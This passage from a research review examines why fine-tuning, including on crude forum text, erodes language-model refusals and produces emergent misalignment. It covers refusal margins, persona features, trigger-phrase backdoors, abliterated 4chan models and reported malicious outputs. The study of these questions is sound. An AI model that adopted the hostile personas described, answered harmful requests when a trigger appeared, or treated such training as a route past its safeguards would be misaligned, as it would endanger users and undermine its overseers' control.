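Here $r_\ell(x)$ is the highest score after layer $\ell$ among a fixed list of tokens typical of refusals, given the request $x$, and $c_\ell(x)$ is the highest among a list typical of compliance. If the top refusal token scores 12 and the top compliance token scores 9, the margin is 3 in favor of refusal.

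In the Llama model with 10,000 extra refusals, the average margin of refusal scores over compliance scores became positive near the last layer. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the refusal scores still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance scores rose earlier and higher, so the margin stayed negative.

Guo and colleagues then ran both versions of the model on the same harmful requests and copied the internal state of one, the donor, into the other, the receiver. They did this at one layer at a time, at the point where the answer begins, and measured

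$$\text{Effect}(\ell)=\frac{\bar m^{(\ell)}-\bar m^{\text{receiver}}}{\bar m^{\text{donor}}-\bar m^{\text{receiver}}}$$

where $\bar m^{(\ell)}$ is the receiver's average final margin after the swap, and the other two terms are the margins without one. An effect of 0 means that the swap changed nothing, and 1 means that it gave the receiver the donor's margin. Swaps in later layers had more effect. Copying the aligned model's last-layer state into the fine-tuned model restored 96.9% of the aligned margin, and the reverse swap made the aligned model's margin negative.

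The 96.9% figure is less informative than it looks because only the final scoring step follows the last layer, so a model given the aligned model's state there should produce almost the same scores. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* uses a last-layer swap as the ceiling for judging swaps at earlier layers. That study used harmful training examples and swapped states throughout the answer. A swap about halfway through Llama's layers restored at least half as many refusals as the last-layer swap, so the break between recognition and refusal doesn't always lie at the very end of the model.

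Guo and colleagues also began the fine-tuned model's answer with a fixed refusal-style opening, such as "I'm sorry", and let the model continue. Without any retraining, this cut the attack success rate from 85.7% to 34.9% in the Llama model with 256 extra refusals, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the one with about 10,000. They argue that a fixed opening contains no knowledge about safety, so the model must have kept that knowledge.

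But *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* found that starting a response with a refusal can make even an unaligned model about as safe as an aligned one. Much of the effect may therefore come from pretraining, where the model learned how to continue an apology. Some of the refusal training also appears to have survived, since the model that received more of it had a much lower final rate and a few safety examples can restore refusals.

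### Evidence from other text models

*DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) measured harm recognition and compliance separately in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, before and after fine-tuning on harmless data. It calculated a compliance direction by subtracting the model's average internal state during refusals from its average during harmful answers to the same prompts, and a harm direction from the difference between its internal states on harmless and harmful prompts. In the middle layers, the two directions were almost at right angles, so the model's state could move along one with little movement along the other.

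Fine-tuning moved the model's internal states for harmful requests much further along the compliance direction than along the harm direction. Harmful and harmless prompts still formed clearly separate groups. This result is more relevant to community text than those from studies that trained on harmful examples, because the training data contained no requests to do harm.

Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, studied three code-writing models that had learned to comply with harmful requests. In the late layers, probes still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones more than 97% of the time. Tian and colleagues trained new probes for each fine-tuned model, so the result shows that the information was still present, but not that the model's original safety mechanism could still use it. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2026) reached a compatible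 conclusion from the weights, that fine-tuning appears to shift safety behaviour to less influential parts of the model instead of erasing it.

### Audio models

Models that answer spoken questions allow a more controlled experiment because fine-tuning usually leaves their audio encoder unchanged. The encoder converts sound into internal states, which a language model uses to write an answer. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) froze the encoders of three such models and fine-tuned the language models with LoRA on harmless spoken questions.

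Before fine-tuning, the models answered between 0.2% and 7.7% of spoken AdvBench requests harmfully. Training on a random quarter of one set of factual questions raised Kimi-Audio's rate only from 4.6% to 5.4%. Training on the quarter whose wording was closest to harmful requests raised it to 87.1%, even though those questions also looked harmless to a person.

Roh and colleagues also measured a refusal signal, the extent to which a model's internal state pointed in the direction associated with refusing. After Audio Flamingo 3 was trained on a quarter of the questions, the signal in a late layer fell from about 186 to 34, and the rate of harmful answers rose from 7.7% to 20.2%. After training on three quarters, the signal was 8 and the rate was 32.1%. The measurements for Qwen2.5-Omni are less reliable because the researchers had only one example of the original model answering a harmful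 request to use in estimating the difference between refusing and complying.

Roh and colleagues conclude that the models still detect harmful content but stop refusing it. In support of this, a written instruction to refuse harmful requests cut harmful answers on AdvBench to between 0% and 0.6% in the most damaged models. A model that could no longer recognize harmful requests could follow that instruction only by refusing indiscriminately. The frozen encoder is weaker evidence and does not establish the conclusion alone, since it only guarantees that the same sound reaches the language model in the same form.

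Roh and colleagues contrast this with text models, in which they say fine-tuning overwrites both detection and refusal. Measurements by Guo, Zhang and their colleagues suggest otherwise. Roh and colleagues base the contrast on earlier studies, including one by He and colleagues, which tested how models answered after fine-tuning rather than whether they still recognised harm.

The same questions could also have opposite effects as speech and as text. Fine-tuning Audio Flamingo 3 on written transcripts of a quarter of the questions lowered its rate of harmful answers to 2.1%, whereas the spoken versions had raised it to 20.2%. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the transcripts did more damage than the speech. The effect of training data on refusals therefore depends on more than its content, even when every example is harmless.

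### What causes the break

One proposed cause of the broken link between recognising harm and refusing is a minority of training examples whose gradients push the weights towards harmful answers. The success of He and colleagues in picking out damaging Alpaca examples supports this idea, and so does the Kimi-Audio result. But when He and colleagues ranked maths problems by how similar the model's internal states were to those for harmful examples, the ranking failed. Training on the 100 most similar problems gave an attack success rate of 18.3%, while training on the 100 least similar gave 47.3%. Their gradient ranking was more consistent.

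Fine-tuning on Guo and colleagues' low-conflict Alpaca examples still left attack success rates above 52%. Conflicting gradients can therefore worsen the damage, but they aren't necessary for it. This is puzzling if refusals depend on only a few directions. In a model with 8 billion weights, a random change would put about a billionth of its squared length into any eight chosen directions, so harmless training should almost always miss the sensitive ones.

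Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, explain how training could reach them anyway. Fine-tuning does not move the weights in a straight line, because each step changes the gradient for the next one. Even if the first steps avoid the sensitive directions, the curvature of the new task can bend the path into them. Under their assumptions, the loss of safety early in training grows at least in proportion to

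$$\lambda\gamma^2t^4$$

where $\lambda$ is the curvature for safety, $\gamma$ measures how strongly the new task bends the path, and $t$ is training time. On this formula, doubling the training time multiplies the minimum damage by sixteen. The proof assumes that the model starts out perfectly aligned, and the formula can't hold for long. In Guo and colleagues' experiments with all the weights, 5,000 examples did about as much damage as 100.

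Kim and colleagues instead blame aggressive training for moving the weights too far from where safety training left them. When they lowered the learning rate in longer runs on Dolly, the attack success rate fell from 15.6% to 8.6%, and the model remained about as useful. But training settings are probably not the whole cause, since fine-tuning on ORCA did almost no damage even without carefully chosen settings.

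Another explanation is that the model learns a general shift from refusing to answering. Wang and colleagues found that a model that learns to answer harmless requests it previously tended to refuse can also start complying with harmful ones. The rise in compliance that Zhang and colleagues measured fits this explanation but would also fit any other cause of weakened refusals.

This shift could matter for forum posts that an aligned model would decline to write, though this is an inference that nobody has tested on forum data. Suppose a developer makes a training pair from a thread, where the prompt asks for an insulting reply to another member and the answer is the real insult. The original model might refuse this prompt, so training would teach it to answer instead, and the change could spread to dangerous requests.

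The effect of fine-tuning would depend on the prompts used in training. If the developer uses a stock instruction such as "What would you tweet?", the original model would probably write something polite, so training would mainly change the tone of an answer it was already willing to give. Continual pretraining on raw posts contains no requests that the model could refuse, so it is less clear that the model would learn to stop refusing at all.

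These explanations can all be partly right. Large updates could move the weights in sensitive directions faster, conflicting examples could do so more directly, and posts the model would have refused to write could teach the model a general habit of answering.

### Predictions for polite and crude forum text

The explanations differ most in whether the tone of the posts should matter. The predictions below are inferences from each explanation.

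| Explanation | Polite forum text | Crude forum text | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile step from recognition to refusal | Weakens refusals if training changes the sensitive weights enough | Similar damage, or more if the wording is less familiar | Internal measurements after training on Alpaca, but not on forum text |
| Conflicting gradients | Little damage unless the replies resemble harmful answers in format or content | More damage if posts contain threats or dangerous advice | Mixed results on instruction and maths data |
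| Aggressive training | Damage depends mainly on the settings | Similar damage with the same settings | Gentler settings helped on Dolly and Alpaca |
| Shift from refusing to answering | Little damage | More damage if the original model would have declined to write the posts | Supported for harmless requests that models tended to refuse |

The tweet experiments by Xing and colleagues come closest to testing the predictions for polite text. Thoughtful posts raised Llama's risk score almost as much as clickbait did. An aligned model would rarely refuse to write thoughtful posts, so learning to answer instead of refuse is unlikely to explain that rise. A fragile last step or aggressive training fits better, since either would be expected to cause damage even when the text is ordinary. However, Qwen2.5 7B became slightly safer after training on the same posts, so polite text does not weaken refusals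 in every model.

The predictions for crude text have not been tested. The junk tweets had low average toxicity, and the people who trained models on swearing or scatological answers did not measure refusals. The model that megasilverfist trained on swearing is an easy place to start, because its comparison model learned nearly the same facts in clean language. Someone could send both models a standard set of harmful requests and compare their refusal–compliance margins.

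A fuller test would train copies of one aligned model on polite and crude posts from the same forum, matched for length and for how predictable they are to the model. The researcher would first record how often the original model declines to write each post, then train with both aggressive and gentle settings. If crude posts did more damage only when the original model would have declined to write them, that would support the explanation that training shifts the model from refusing to answering. If polite and crude posts did equal damage and gentle settings prevented most of it, aggressive training would be the better explanation.

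## Inside the model: whether a crude voice brings a character with it

A fine-tuned model might suggest that someone who only mentioned being bored take old pills. The most developed explanation is that fine-tuning changes which character the model writes as. Weakened refusals explain why a model answers a question about poison, but not why it offers harmful advice that nobody asked for.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the idea its current form in *The Persona Selection Model*, though they credit earlier writers with the substance. To predict how a forum argument will continue, a model has to predict what each participant would say, given that person's aims and manner. Pretraining therefore teaches it to write as a great many characters, real and fictional. Later training selects one of them, the helpful assistant, and refines it.

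On this view, every training example is evidence about the assistant. If the data pair a prompt $x$ with an answer $y$, training should make the assistant more like the sort of character who would say $y$ in reply to $x$. Marks and colleagues give the example of a model that was trained to use archaic names for birds and also began to say that the United States has 38 states. A person who used those names would probably have lived in the nineteenth century, when that was true. Similarly, someone who hides security holes in code is probably untrustworthy in other ways. If the user asked for insecure code, though, the same answer shows only that the assistant follows instructions, and Betley and colleagues found no broad misalignment in that case.

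### How swearing could make hostility likelier

The explanation has a simple mathematical form. Suppose the model has a weight $w_k$ for each character $k$, which is the probability that it will answer as that character. After training on data $D$, the new weight is

$$w_k' = \frac{w_k\,P(D\mid k)}{\sum_j w_j\,P(D\mid j)}$$

where $P(D\mid k)$ is the probability that character $k$ would have written the data. The denominator makes the weights add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. Fine-tuning does not literally carry out the calculation, so the formula is a better guide to the direction of a change than to its size.

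A hypothetical model has three characters, one polite, one crude but kind, and one crude and hostile, with invented starting weights. The table shows the effect of training it either on harmless answers full of swearing or on openly hostile posts. Likelihoods are relative to the polite character's.

| Character | Starting weight | Likelihood of swearing | Weight after swearing | Likelihood of hostile posts | Weight after hostile posts |
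|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | 0.98 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.13 |
| Crude but kind | 0.015 | 100 | 0.50 | 100 | 0.20 |
| Crude and hostile | 0.005 | 100 | 0.17 | 1,000 | 0.67 |

For the swearing data, the products of weight and likelihood are 0.98, 1.5 and 0.5. Dividing each by their sum, 2.98, gives the new weights. The hostile character's weight rises more than thirtyfold although the data contain no hostility, because a hostile person who swears is as likely to write such text as a kind person who swears.

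Swearing alone, however, can't make the hostile character dominant. It leaves the two crude characters in their original ratio of three to one, so the hostile one's weight can't exceed 0.25 no matter how much swearing the data contain. Hostile posts change that ratio. If they are ten times as likely under the hostile character as under the kind one, the hostile character ends up with two thirds of the weight. Crude posts that are also plainly kind shift the ratio toward the kind character. If the hostile character were only 10 times as likely as the polite one to have written them, instead of 100, its weight would end at 0.02.

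The starting ratio matters as much as the fine-tuning data. If most people who swear in the pretraining text are cruel, the model associates swearing with cruelty from the start. The answers in *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* roughly match the mixture in the swearing column, with a lot of harmless rudeness and a little malice.

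None of this directly predicts weakened refusals. A crude but kind character can still decline, in crude words, to help with a poisoning.

### How OpenAI found the toxic and sarcastic features

If fine-tuning changes the character, the change should be visible in the model's internal activity. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* looked for such a change in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents each internal state as a combination of 64 features from a dictionary of 2.1 million. OpenAI's researchers trained the autoencoder on the base model's activity on pretraining text because they assumed that the important features form before a model becomes an assistant.

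Their search had four steps:

1. They measured each feature's average activity on 44 test questions, before and after fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code or bad advice.
2. They kept the 1,000 features whose activity rose most across nine misaligned models.
3. They added each feature's direction to the original GPT-4o's internal states as it answered, and picked the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent.
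4. They subtracted the same directions from the misaligned models to see whether their answers improved.

The "toxic persona" feature was the most effective. Raising it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character. Lowering it nearly eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that lowering it worked less well on a model trained to give bad legal advice. In the main set of fine-tuning experiments, the change in this feature alone also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one.

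To interpret the feature, the researchers looked for the text that activated it most strongly. In web text, this was mainly speech by morally questionable characters. One passage quotes two German servicemen in the Second World War laughing about firing on a crowd. In another, a fan-fiction character schemes to force a marriage. In chat logs, the feature responded to offensive passages and to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards), especially jailbreaks that tell the model to play someone without rules. The passages have little subject matter in common, but they share a kind of speaker.

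Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm. One responds to long passages of deliberately terrible advice, such as a mock exercise class that tells readers to push through unbearable pain and a satirical guide for executives who want a hostile workplace. Others respond to sarcastic remarks reported in articles, sarcastic lines in fiction, ironic lists of what not to do, and scathing reviews. Many forums are full of such writing, so a model trained on a sarcastic forum might learn to give terrible advice without the cues that told members it was a joke. This is an inference from the features, and the researchers did not test it.

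The features also had different effects. Raising the toxic feature led GPT-4o to recommend more illegal acts but not to make more factual errors, whereas raising one of the sarcasm features did produce errors. Models trained on blatantly wrong advice activated sarcasm features and gave more absurd answers, while those trained on subtly wrong advice activated a feature for understatement instead. No misaligned model behaved exactly like GPT-4o with a single feature raised, so the character is probably a blend of features.

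Further evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and receives only a score for each. OpenAI's researchers rewarded o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, for giving bad advice or insecure code. It became broadly misaligned even though it had no malicious text to imitate. In its reasoning, it sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy persona" or as some persona other than ChatGPT. A score carries much less information than a page of text, which suggests the training strengthened a character the model could already write.

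Vetter and colleagues found similar features in four open models. Fine-tuning on harmful data amplified features for sarcasm, deception and jailbreak characters, and suppressed features for safety and for being an assistant. Raising a single feature in an aligned model caused up to 62% of its answers to be misaligned.

These steering experiments show that a feature can cause misalignment. They are weaker evidence that fine-tuning works through the same feature, because adding one direction to every internal state is a crude intervention, and OpenAI reports that the outputs are sometimes incoherent or end abruptly. The features' names also depend on how people interpret example passages. Marks and colleagues add that features carried over from pretraining may simply be easier to interpret than newly learned ones, which would make the evidence for the persona explanation look stronger than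 it is.

### Why a bad character is easier to learn than a bad habit

A model trained on harmful medical advice could learn to give bad advice about medicine and behave well otherwise. This narrow change would fit the training data just as well as a general one. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, a paper at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, examined why models tend to become generally bad instead.

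The researchers showed that the narrow solution exists by training models to learn it with a KL divergence penalty, which discourages one set of answer probabilities from moving away from another. They then compared the internal directions for narrow and general misalignment. The general direction reached a lower loss, held up better under random disturbance, and had more influence on the model's predictions for ordinary pretraining text. The last result means that pretraining had already made this direction important. A narrow solution has to combine the bad behaviour with a rule about when to apply it, and training on the harmful examples alone does not require the model to learn that rule.

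*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tested this role more directly. It identified a small set of internal directions that four unrelated harmful subjects had in common before any fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmful data produced 27.7% misaligned answers. When the researchers removed those directions from the model's internal activity throughout training, the rate was 0.0%. Adding the directions to a model that had never been fine-tuned produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. The removal experiment is better evidence than adding the directions alone, because it shows that they were necessary for this training's broad effect.

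The same study found that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects increased broad misalignment, as the weight formula predicts. Bad answers about medicine alone could come from ignorance, but someone who gives bad answers about medicine, money and cars is more likely to be malicious. Training on a consistently hostile forum that covers many subjects might therefore do more damage than training on an equally hostile forum about one hobby.

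All these results come from training on harmful data. A crude manner may also be easier to learn as a general trait than as one confined to a single topic, but that would only spread the style, and a model can swear on every topic without taking on a malicious character.

### Erosion of earlier training

Giordani (2025) proposes in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* that fine-tuning on insecure code erodes the earlier alignment training and lets the base model's behaviour return, rather than adding a new character.

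Giordani compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, the aligned model, and the aligned model after training on insecure code. One test used an answer in which the model wishes it could kill dangerous humans. The aligned model gave this answer a low probability, while the base and insecure-code models gave it much higher probabilities that were similar to each other. After the words "I wish I could", the aligned model favoured continuations such as "help". The other two spread their probability more widely, including over "control" and "erase".

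Giordani also computed the weight updates that the same insecure code would cause when the user asked for it for teaching purposes and when the user did not. The updates from the two framings were often unrelated or even opposed. But he subtracted the average update before comparing them. If two groups of updates mostly agree, subtracting what they share leaves only their difference, which has opposite signs in the two groups. The real updates may therefore conflict less than the comparison suggests. The result also fits the persona explanation, because the two framings imply different authors.

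In the worked case, erosion and a change of character would look identical after training on swearing. Cutting the polite character's weight to a hundredth of its original value, with no change to the others, also gives 0.33, 0.50 and 0.17. Training on hostile posts would separate the two accounts. If training only erodes the polite assistant, the hostile character's weight should stay at 0.17, whatever the posts contain. If training selects the most likely author, that weight should rise to 0.67.

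Two findings count against erosion as the whole explanation. General erosion of safety training should have weakened refusals and caused broad misalignment together, but Betley and colleagues produced each largely without the other. OpenAI's version of GPT-4o without refusal training also became about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary GPT-4o after training on bad advice, and loss of refusal training cannot explain that result.

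However, that version had received other training as an assistant, so its general assistant manner could still have eroded. This kind of erosion may matter more for community text, because fine-tuning on it is meant to make a model sound less like an assistant. The two processes can also happen at once. Vetter and colleagues found that assistant features weaken while deceptive ones strengthen, which looks like both.

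### Character as a lasting disposition

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, amend the persona explanation by separating "character", a lasting disposition that a model learns in training, from "persona", the visible expression of that disposition in a particular conversation. The persona explanation tends to merge the two. If they are separate, a model could have a bad character that appears only when something in the prompt brings it out.

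To test this, they had GPT-5 answer 6,000 questions in each of three subjects while playing an evil assistant. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on these answers and compared them with models trained on merely incorrect advice. The evil data produced much stronger misalignment and left scores on the MMLU exam nearly unchanged. The incorrect advice lowered exam scores and produced almost no misalignment, in contrast to OpenAI's results with GPT-4o. It isn't surprising that overtly malicious answers teach malice, but the comparison shows that a model can change its disposition without losing knowledge.

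The models' responses to harmful requests are more relevant to forum bots. Su and colleagues put such requests in prompts that suited the character each model had learned, without asking it to role-play. Before fine-tuning, the models gave usable harmful help in at most 1% of cases. Afterwards, the evil version of Llama did so in 76% of cases and the evil version of Qwen in 81%. The rates for Llama and Qwen were 56% and 45% when trained to flatter the user, and 72% and 81% when trained to make things up. A change of character may therefore weaken refusals even when the new character, like these last two, is not malicious.

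In a related test, the researchers trained models on 500 evil answers to prompts that began with a trigger phrase and 500 good answers to prompts without it. Without the trigger, these models still refused 95% to 97% of harmful requests. When the trigger was combined with a matching prompt, they gave harmful help 89% to 95% of the time. In a model trained on forum text, slang and in-jokes might act as an accidental trigger.

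Su and colleagues found that answers with more evil content had internal states further along an "evil" direction. They acknowledge that this is a correlation. Their misalignment score excludes answers that are only rude, so it would miss much of what a model is likely to learn from a crude forum.

### Loss of distinct characters

*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the persona selection model does not predict how coherent the new character will be. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) argue that fine-tuning on harmful data also damages a language model's ability to keep characters distinct.

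Researchers asked models to play 100 people, such as a Himalayan tour guide, and to rate 30 moral statements from 0 to 5 in each role, ten times over. Each model had three versions: the original, one trained on secure code and one trained on insecure code. The role-play lost most of its subtlety after the extra training. The original GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 for 19% of its ratings, compared with 48% for the secure-code version and 73% for the insecure-code version.

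The ratings also became less repeatable. Across four model families, the measure of repeatability fell by an average of 75% after fine-tuning on insecure code and 60% after fine-tuning on secure code. Most of the loss therefore came from fine-tuning itself, but the insecure-code models' ratings more often jumped by two or more points. GPT-4o's ratings for the same person and statement differed by at least four points in 109 of 3,000 cases after insecure code, compared with 2 after secure code. None of the insecure-code models lost a detectable amount of general knowledge.

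When Costa and Vicente told the original models to play toxic characters, the models' moral ratings for care and fairness dropped. But most models fine-tuned on insecure code, answering as themselves, rated nearly everything highly, including care and fairness. This looks more like confusion than the adoption of a dark character, although a deceptive character might also claim to value fairness.

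Costa and Vicente then looked for the loss inside Qwen3-235B. They recorded its internal states for 1,000 role-play prompts and calculated the participation ratio,

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the amount of variation between characters along direction $i$. If the variation were spread evenly over ten directions, the ratio would be 10, and if it all lay along one, the ratio would be 1. In the last layer, the insecure-code version scored 10.5% below the original, a fall about seven percentage points larger than the secure-code version's. Averaged over all 94 layers, the difference between the two was only half a point. The evidence comes from one training run per version, and this model's answers to open-ended questions had become much less coherent even after training on secure code.

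The large effect of harmless training may matter most for community text. Training on human-written data has tended to make models incoherent, and a model that can no longer stay in one role might give a malicious answer to one question and a kind answer to the next. Someone who asked it only a few questions could easily conclude that it had a hidden character.

*Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues) offers another explanation, one that doesn't involve characters. A model's features overlap, so training that strengthens one also strengthens its neighbours, in proportion to how similar their directions are. If the feature for swearing lies close to the one for contempt, training on swearing would strengthen both, as the persona explanation also predicts. But overlap would spread the effect to any nearby feature, including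 features that no single person would combine.

### Whether profanity has its own direction

The profanity-trained model came across as rude, while other misaligned models seemed theatrically evil. A preliminary follow-up looked for a corresponding internal difference among six misaligned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. For each version, it extracted the internal direction that best induced misalignment, then compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical ones, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites.

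| Pair of training sets | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Bad medical advice, two independent versions | 0.85 |
| Risky finance and dangerous sports advice | 0.75 |
| Profanity and malicious code | 0.41 |
| Malicious code and bad medical advice | −0.08 and −0.13 |
| Profanity and bad medical advice | −0.24 and −0.21 |

Training on profanity and training on bad medical advice moved the model in unrelated or slightly opposed directions. But the profanity direction was moderately similar to the malicious-code direction, so the results don't separate profanity from every other kind of misalignment. The same person trained both of those models, and some of the similarity may come from a shared procedure. Each direction also came from the layer that worked best for that model, and directions from different layers are not strictly comparable. Apart from the two medical versions, each dataset had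 a single training run.

Other work found more similarities between misaligned models. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* took a direction from one misaligned Qwen model and used it to reduce misalignment in models trained on different datasets. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* found that fine-tuning on different harmful tasks changed the weights in similar ways.

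Low similarity does not prove that two models became misaligned through different mechanisms, either. In the Qwen study, a minimal form of LoRA learned a direction with a similarity of only 0.04 to the main misalignment direction, yet their effects converged later in the model. Training on profanity and training on bad advice could likewise produce different directions whose effects converge. The follow-up provides some support for this. Adding the profanity and malicious-code directions to models trained on bad advice made them more misaligned, though the reverse worked much less well.

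If profanity has its own direction, a developer who checks a forum-trained model only for the direction associated with bad medical advice could miss a change towards contempt.

### The toxic feature and human-written text

Almost all the evidence for persona features comes from model-written data. In OpenAI's tests with human-written data, the toxic persona feature was barely active.

The feature is very sensitive, so its inactivity is informative. In mixtures of good and bad model-written data, its activity rose substantially when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the models still gave no misaligned answers. If the human-written data had moved GPT-4o even part of the way towards the toxic character, the feature would probably have become more active. This makes it less likely that ordinary human writing gives a model a malicious tendency that the test questions missed.

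The persona explanation is consistent with the result. Most people who get a maths problem wrong or leave a security hole in a real project mean well, so their mistakes are poor evidence of malice. Similarly, people who describe tyrants are rarely tyrants themselves, which would explain why Vetter and colleagues' documents about villains did not reliably cause misalignment.

But this explanation can fit any outcome after the fact, so it needs a test it could fail. A researcher could prompt an aligned model to play three characters, one polite, one kind but crude, and one hostile, and record the probability it assigns to a forum's posts in each role. Those probabilities would supply the likelihoods in the weight formula before any fine-tuning, and the researcher could then use the formula to predict which forums should do the most damage.

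OpenAI's researchers also chose the toxic feature by studying models trained on model-written advice and code, so training on forum posts may activate a different one. Features for sarcasm and scathing reviews are closer to how many forum members write. Nobody had selected the human-written data for a crude or hostile tone. The result is mildly reassuring for a forum whose members are blunt but help one another. But where contempt is the normal tone, the posts suggest a hostile author, and tests on maths answers and Python functions provide little evidence about what a model would learn from them.

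## Models that people have built from community text

None of the experiments above trained an aligned model on a truly abusive forum and then tested its refusals. Hobbyists, however, have been training models on that kind of text since 2022. A released model can show that forum text erodes safety training only if it was aligned to begin with and someone tested its refusals before and after the fine-tuning. None of the 4chan models described here meets both conditions, though one probably meets the first.

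### GPT-4chan and its truthfulness score

In June 2022, Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a large YouTube following, released GPT-4chan. According to the *GPT-4chan* model card, he fine-tuned an open model, GPT-J 6B, for one pass over three and a half years of posts from /pol/, 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. *Automated Trolling* puts the collection at more than 134 million posts. The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, reported that Kilcher's bots then wrote over 30,000 posts on the board in a few days. Hugging Face restricted and soon disabled access to the model, but people had already downloaded it more than 1,400 times.

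GPT-4chan was fine-tuned from GPT-J, a base model. On the *GPT-J 6B* model card, EleutherAI recommends that a person filter the model's output. GPT-J had no safety training to lose, so GPT-4chan's hate speech shows only that a model can learn a forum's opinions and manner from its posts.

Kilcher's more surprising claim was that fine-tuning on 4chan "measurably leads to a more truthful model" (Fortune, 2022). GPT-4chan scored higher than GPT-J and GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The Gradient's analysis disputes his claim. On the multiple-choice version of the test, all three models did worse than random guessing because they had absorbed the misconceptions it targets. Fine-tuning may have raised GPT-4chan's score simply by making its choices more random. In the version where models write their own answers, irrelevant replies count as truthful,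 and a bot trained on forum posts gives many of them.

A later model trained on the same board, frzr-labs' *Yotsuba*, had the opposite result. Its developers continued the pretraining of Qwen 2.5 7B on more than 2 million /pol/ threads, and the model's score on a multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA fell from 56.3 to 48.5. They attribute the fall to conspiracy theories and satire. It may also reflect general deterioration, since the score on one mathematics test dropped from 36.3 to 27.8. Many of the threads discuss images that the model never saw, which the developers consider a likely cause of incoherence. The two TruthfulQA results are compatible if GPT-J started below chance and Qwen above it, because a drift towards random answers would then raise GPT-J's score and lower Qwen's.

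Yotsuba's developers published results from before and after fine-tuning on three tests of bias and ethics, which is more than most hobbyists do. Accuracy on a test of social bias fell by 1.8 points, preference for stereotyped sentences rose by 2.4, and accuracy on moral judgements rose by 1.2. These changes are small, but the developers report that the model consistently reproduces /pol/'s tone, slang and topics. All three tests score choices between fixed options, so a model can write like /pol/ and still score almost the same. The developers did not test refusals, and they appear to have started from Qwen's base model rather than an aligned version.

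### The newer GPT4chan models

In *GPT4chan Series Release*, the developer v2ray introduced fine-tunes of two base models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B-Base-2501, and called them the first serious 4chan fine-tunes in a long time. The data came mostly from 2023 and left out /pol/, so these models learned from different parts of the site than GPT-4chan did. v2ray wanted an instant version of 4chan to talk to, advised users to moderate the output before posting it, and reported no safety tests.

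Another hobbyist, wassname, made *GPT4chan-8B-sft-ultrachat* by training the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on a mix of v2ray's data and ordinary assistant conversations. One of the two sample exchanges resembles the "ruler of the world" question that researchers use to detect broad misalignment. The prompt asked the model how it would arrange all the matter within its control. Its reply called the question meaningless, said it was going to bed, and repeated "I love you" five times. In the other sample, the model repeated the same few questions until the reply ended. A phrase search might count the first answer as a refusal, and a judge model might mark it as evasive or hostile, but it is mostly incoherent. Two samples picked by the developer can't establish how often the model produces such replies.

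### Assistant_Pepe

The Assistant_Pepe models, released in 2026 by a developer with the username SicariusSicariiStuff, are more useful as assistants. The developer wanted to maximise both helpfulness and "shitposting" while making the models less positive, and trained them partly on 4chan data. The models write code and stories, and insult users who say something foolish.

Featherless' *Assistant_Pepe_8B* (2026) page lists UltraLong-1M-Instruct_Abliterated as the smallest model's starting point. "Abliterated" means that someone had already suppressed the internal direction associated with refusing. The developer's rating of 8.8 out of 10 for lack of censorship is therefore not evidence that 4chan text removed any censorship.

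The starting point of the 70-billion-parameter model is harder to establish. On the card for SicariusSicariiStuff's *Assistant_Pepe_70B* (2026), the developer credits the "Llama 3.1 70B base", and Featherless' *Assistant_Pepe_70B* (2026) page repeats the phrase. This could mean Meta's base model, but hobbyists also use "base" for whatever model they start from, and the same card uses it for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an aligned model. Fine-tuning could have eroded refusals only if the developer started from the Instruct version, because Meta's base model had none to erode. Nobody has published the comparison that would show such erosion.

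The developer rates this model 9.5 out of 10, where 10 means completely uncensored. The card does not define the scale further or describe how the model was tested, so the rating is best read as the developer's own description. The Uncensored General Intelligence (UGI) leaderboard, which rewards both knowledge and willingness to answer, offers some outside support. The developer reports that the model ranked first among 70-billion-parameter models on it in April 2026. A high rank shows that the finished model answers freely, but does not show what it would have refused before the training.

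The main claim about ability comes from the same leaderboard. Assistant_Pepe's card appears to list a score of 35.25 on the leaderboard's separate intelligence measure, compared with 30.87 for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and 31.37 for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The developer takes this as evidence that 4chan data improves models. But the training data also included other material, and the developer chose the released version from several candidates, which makes a lucky score more likely. An earlier model by the same developer, *Negative_LLAMA_70B*, also led its size class in January 2025, and on its card the developer credits a private dataset meant to allow complete freedom in roleplay, rather than 4chan data.

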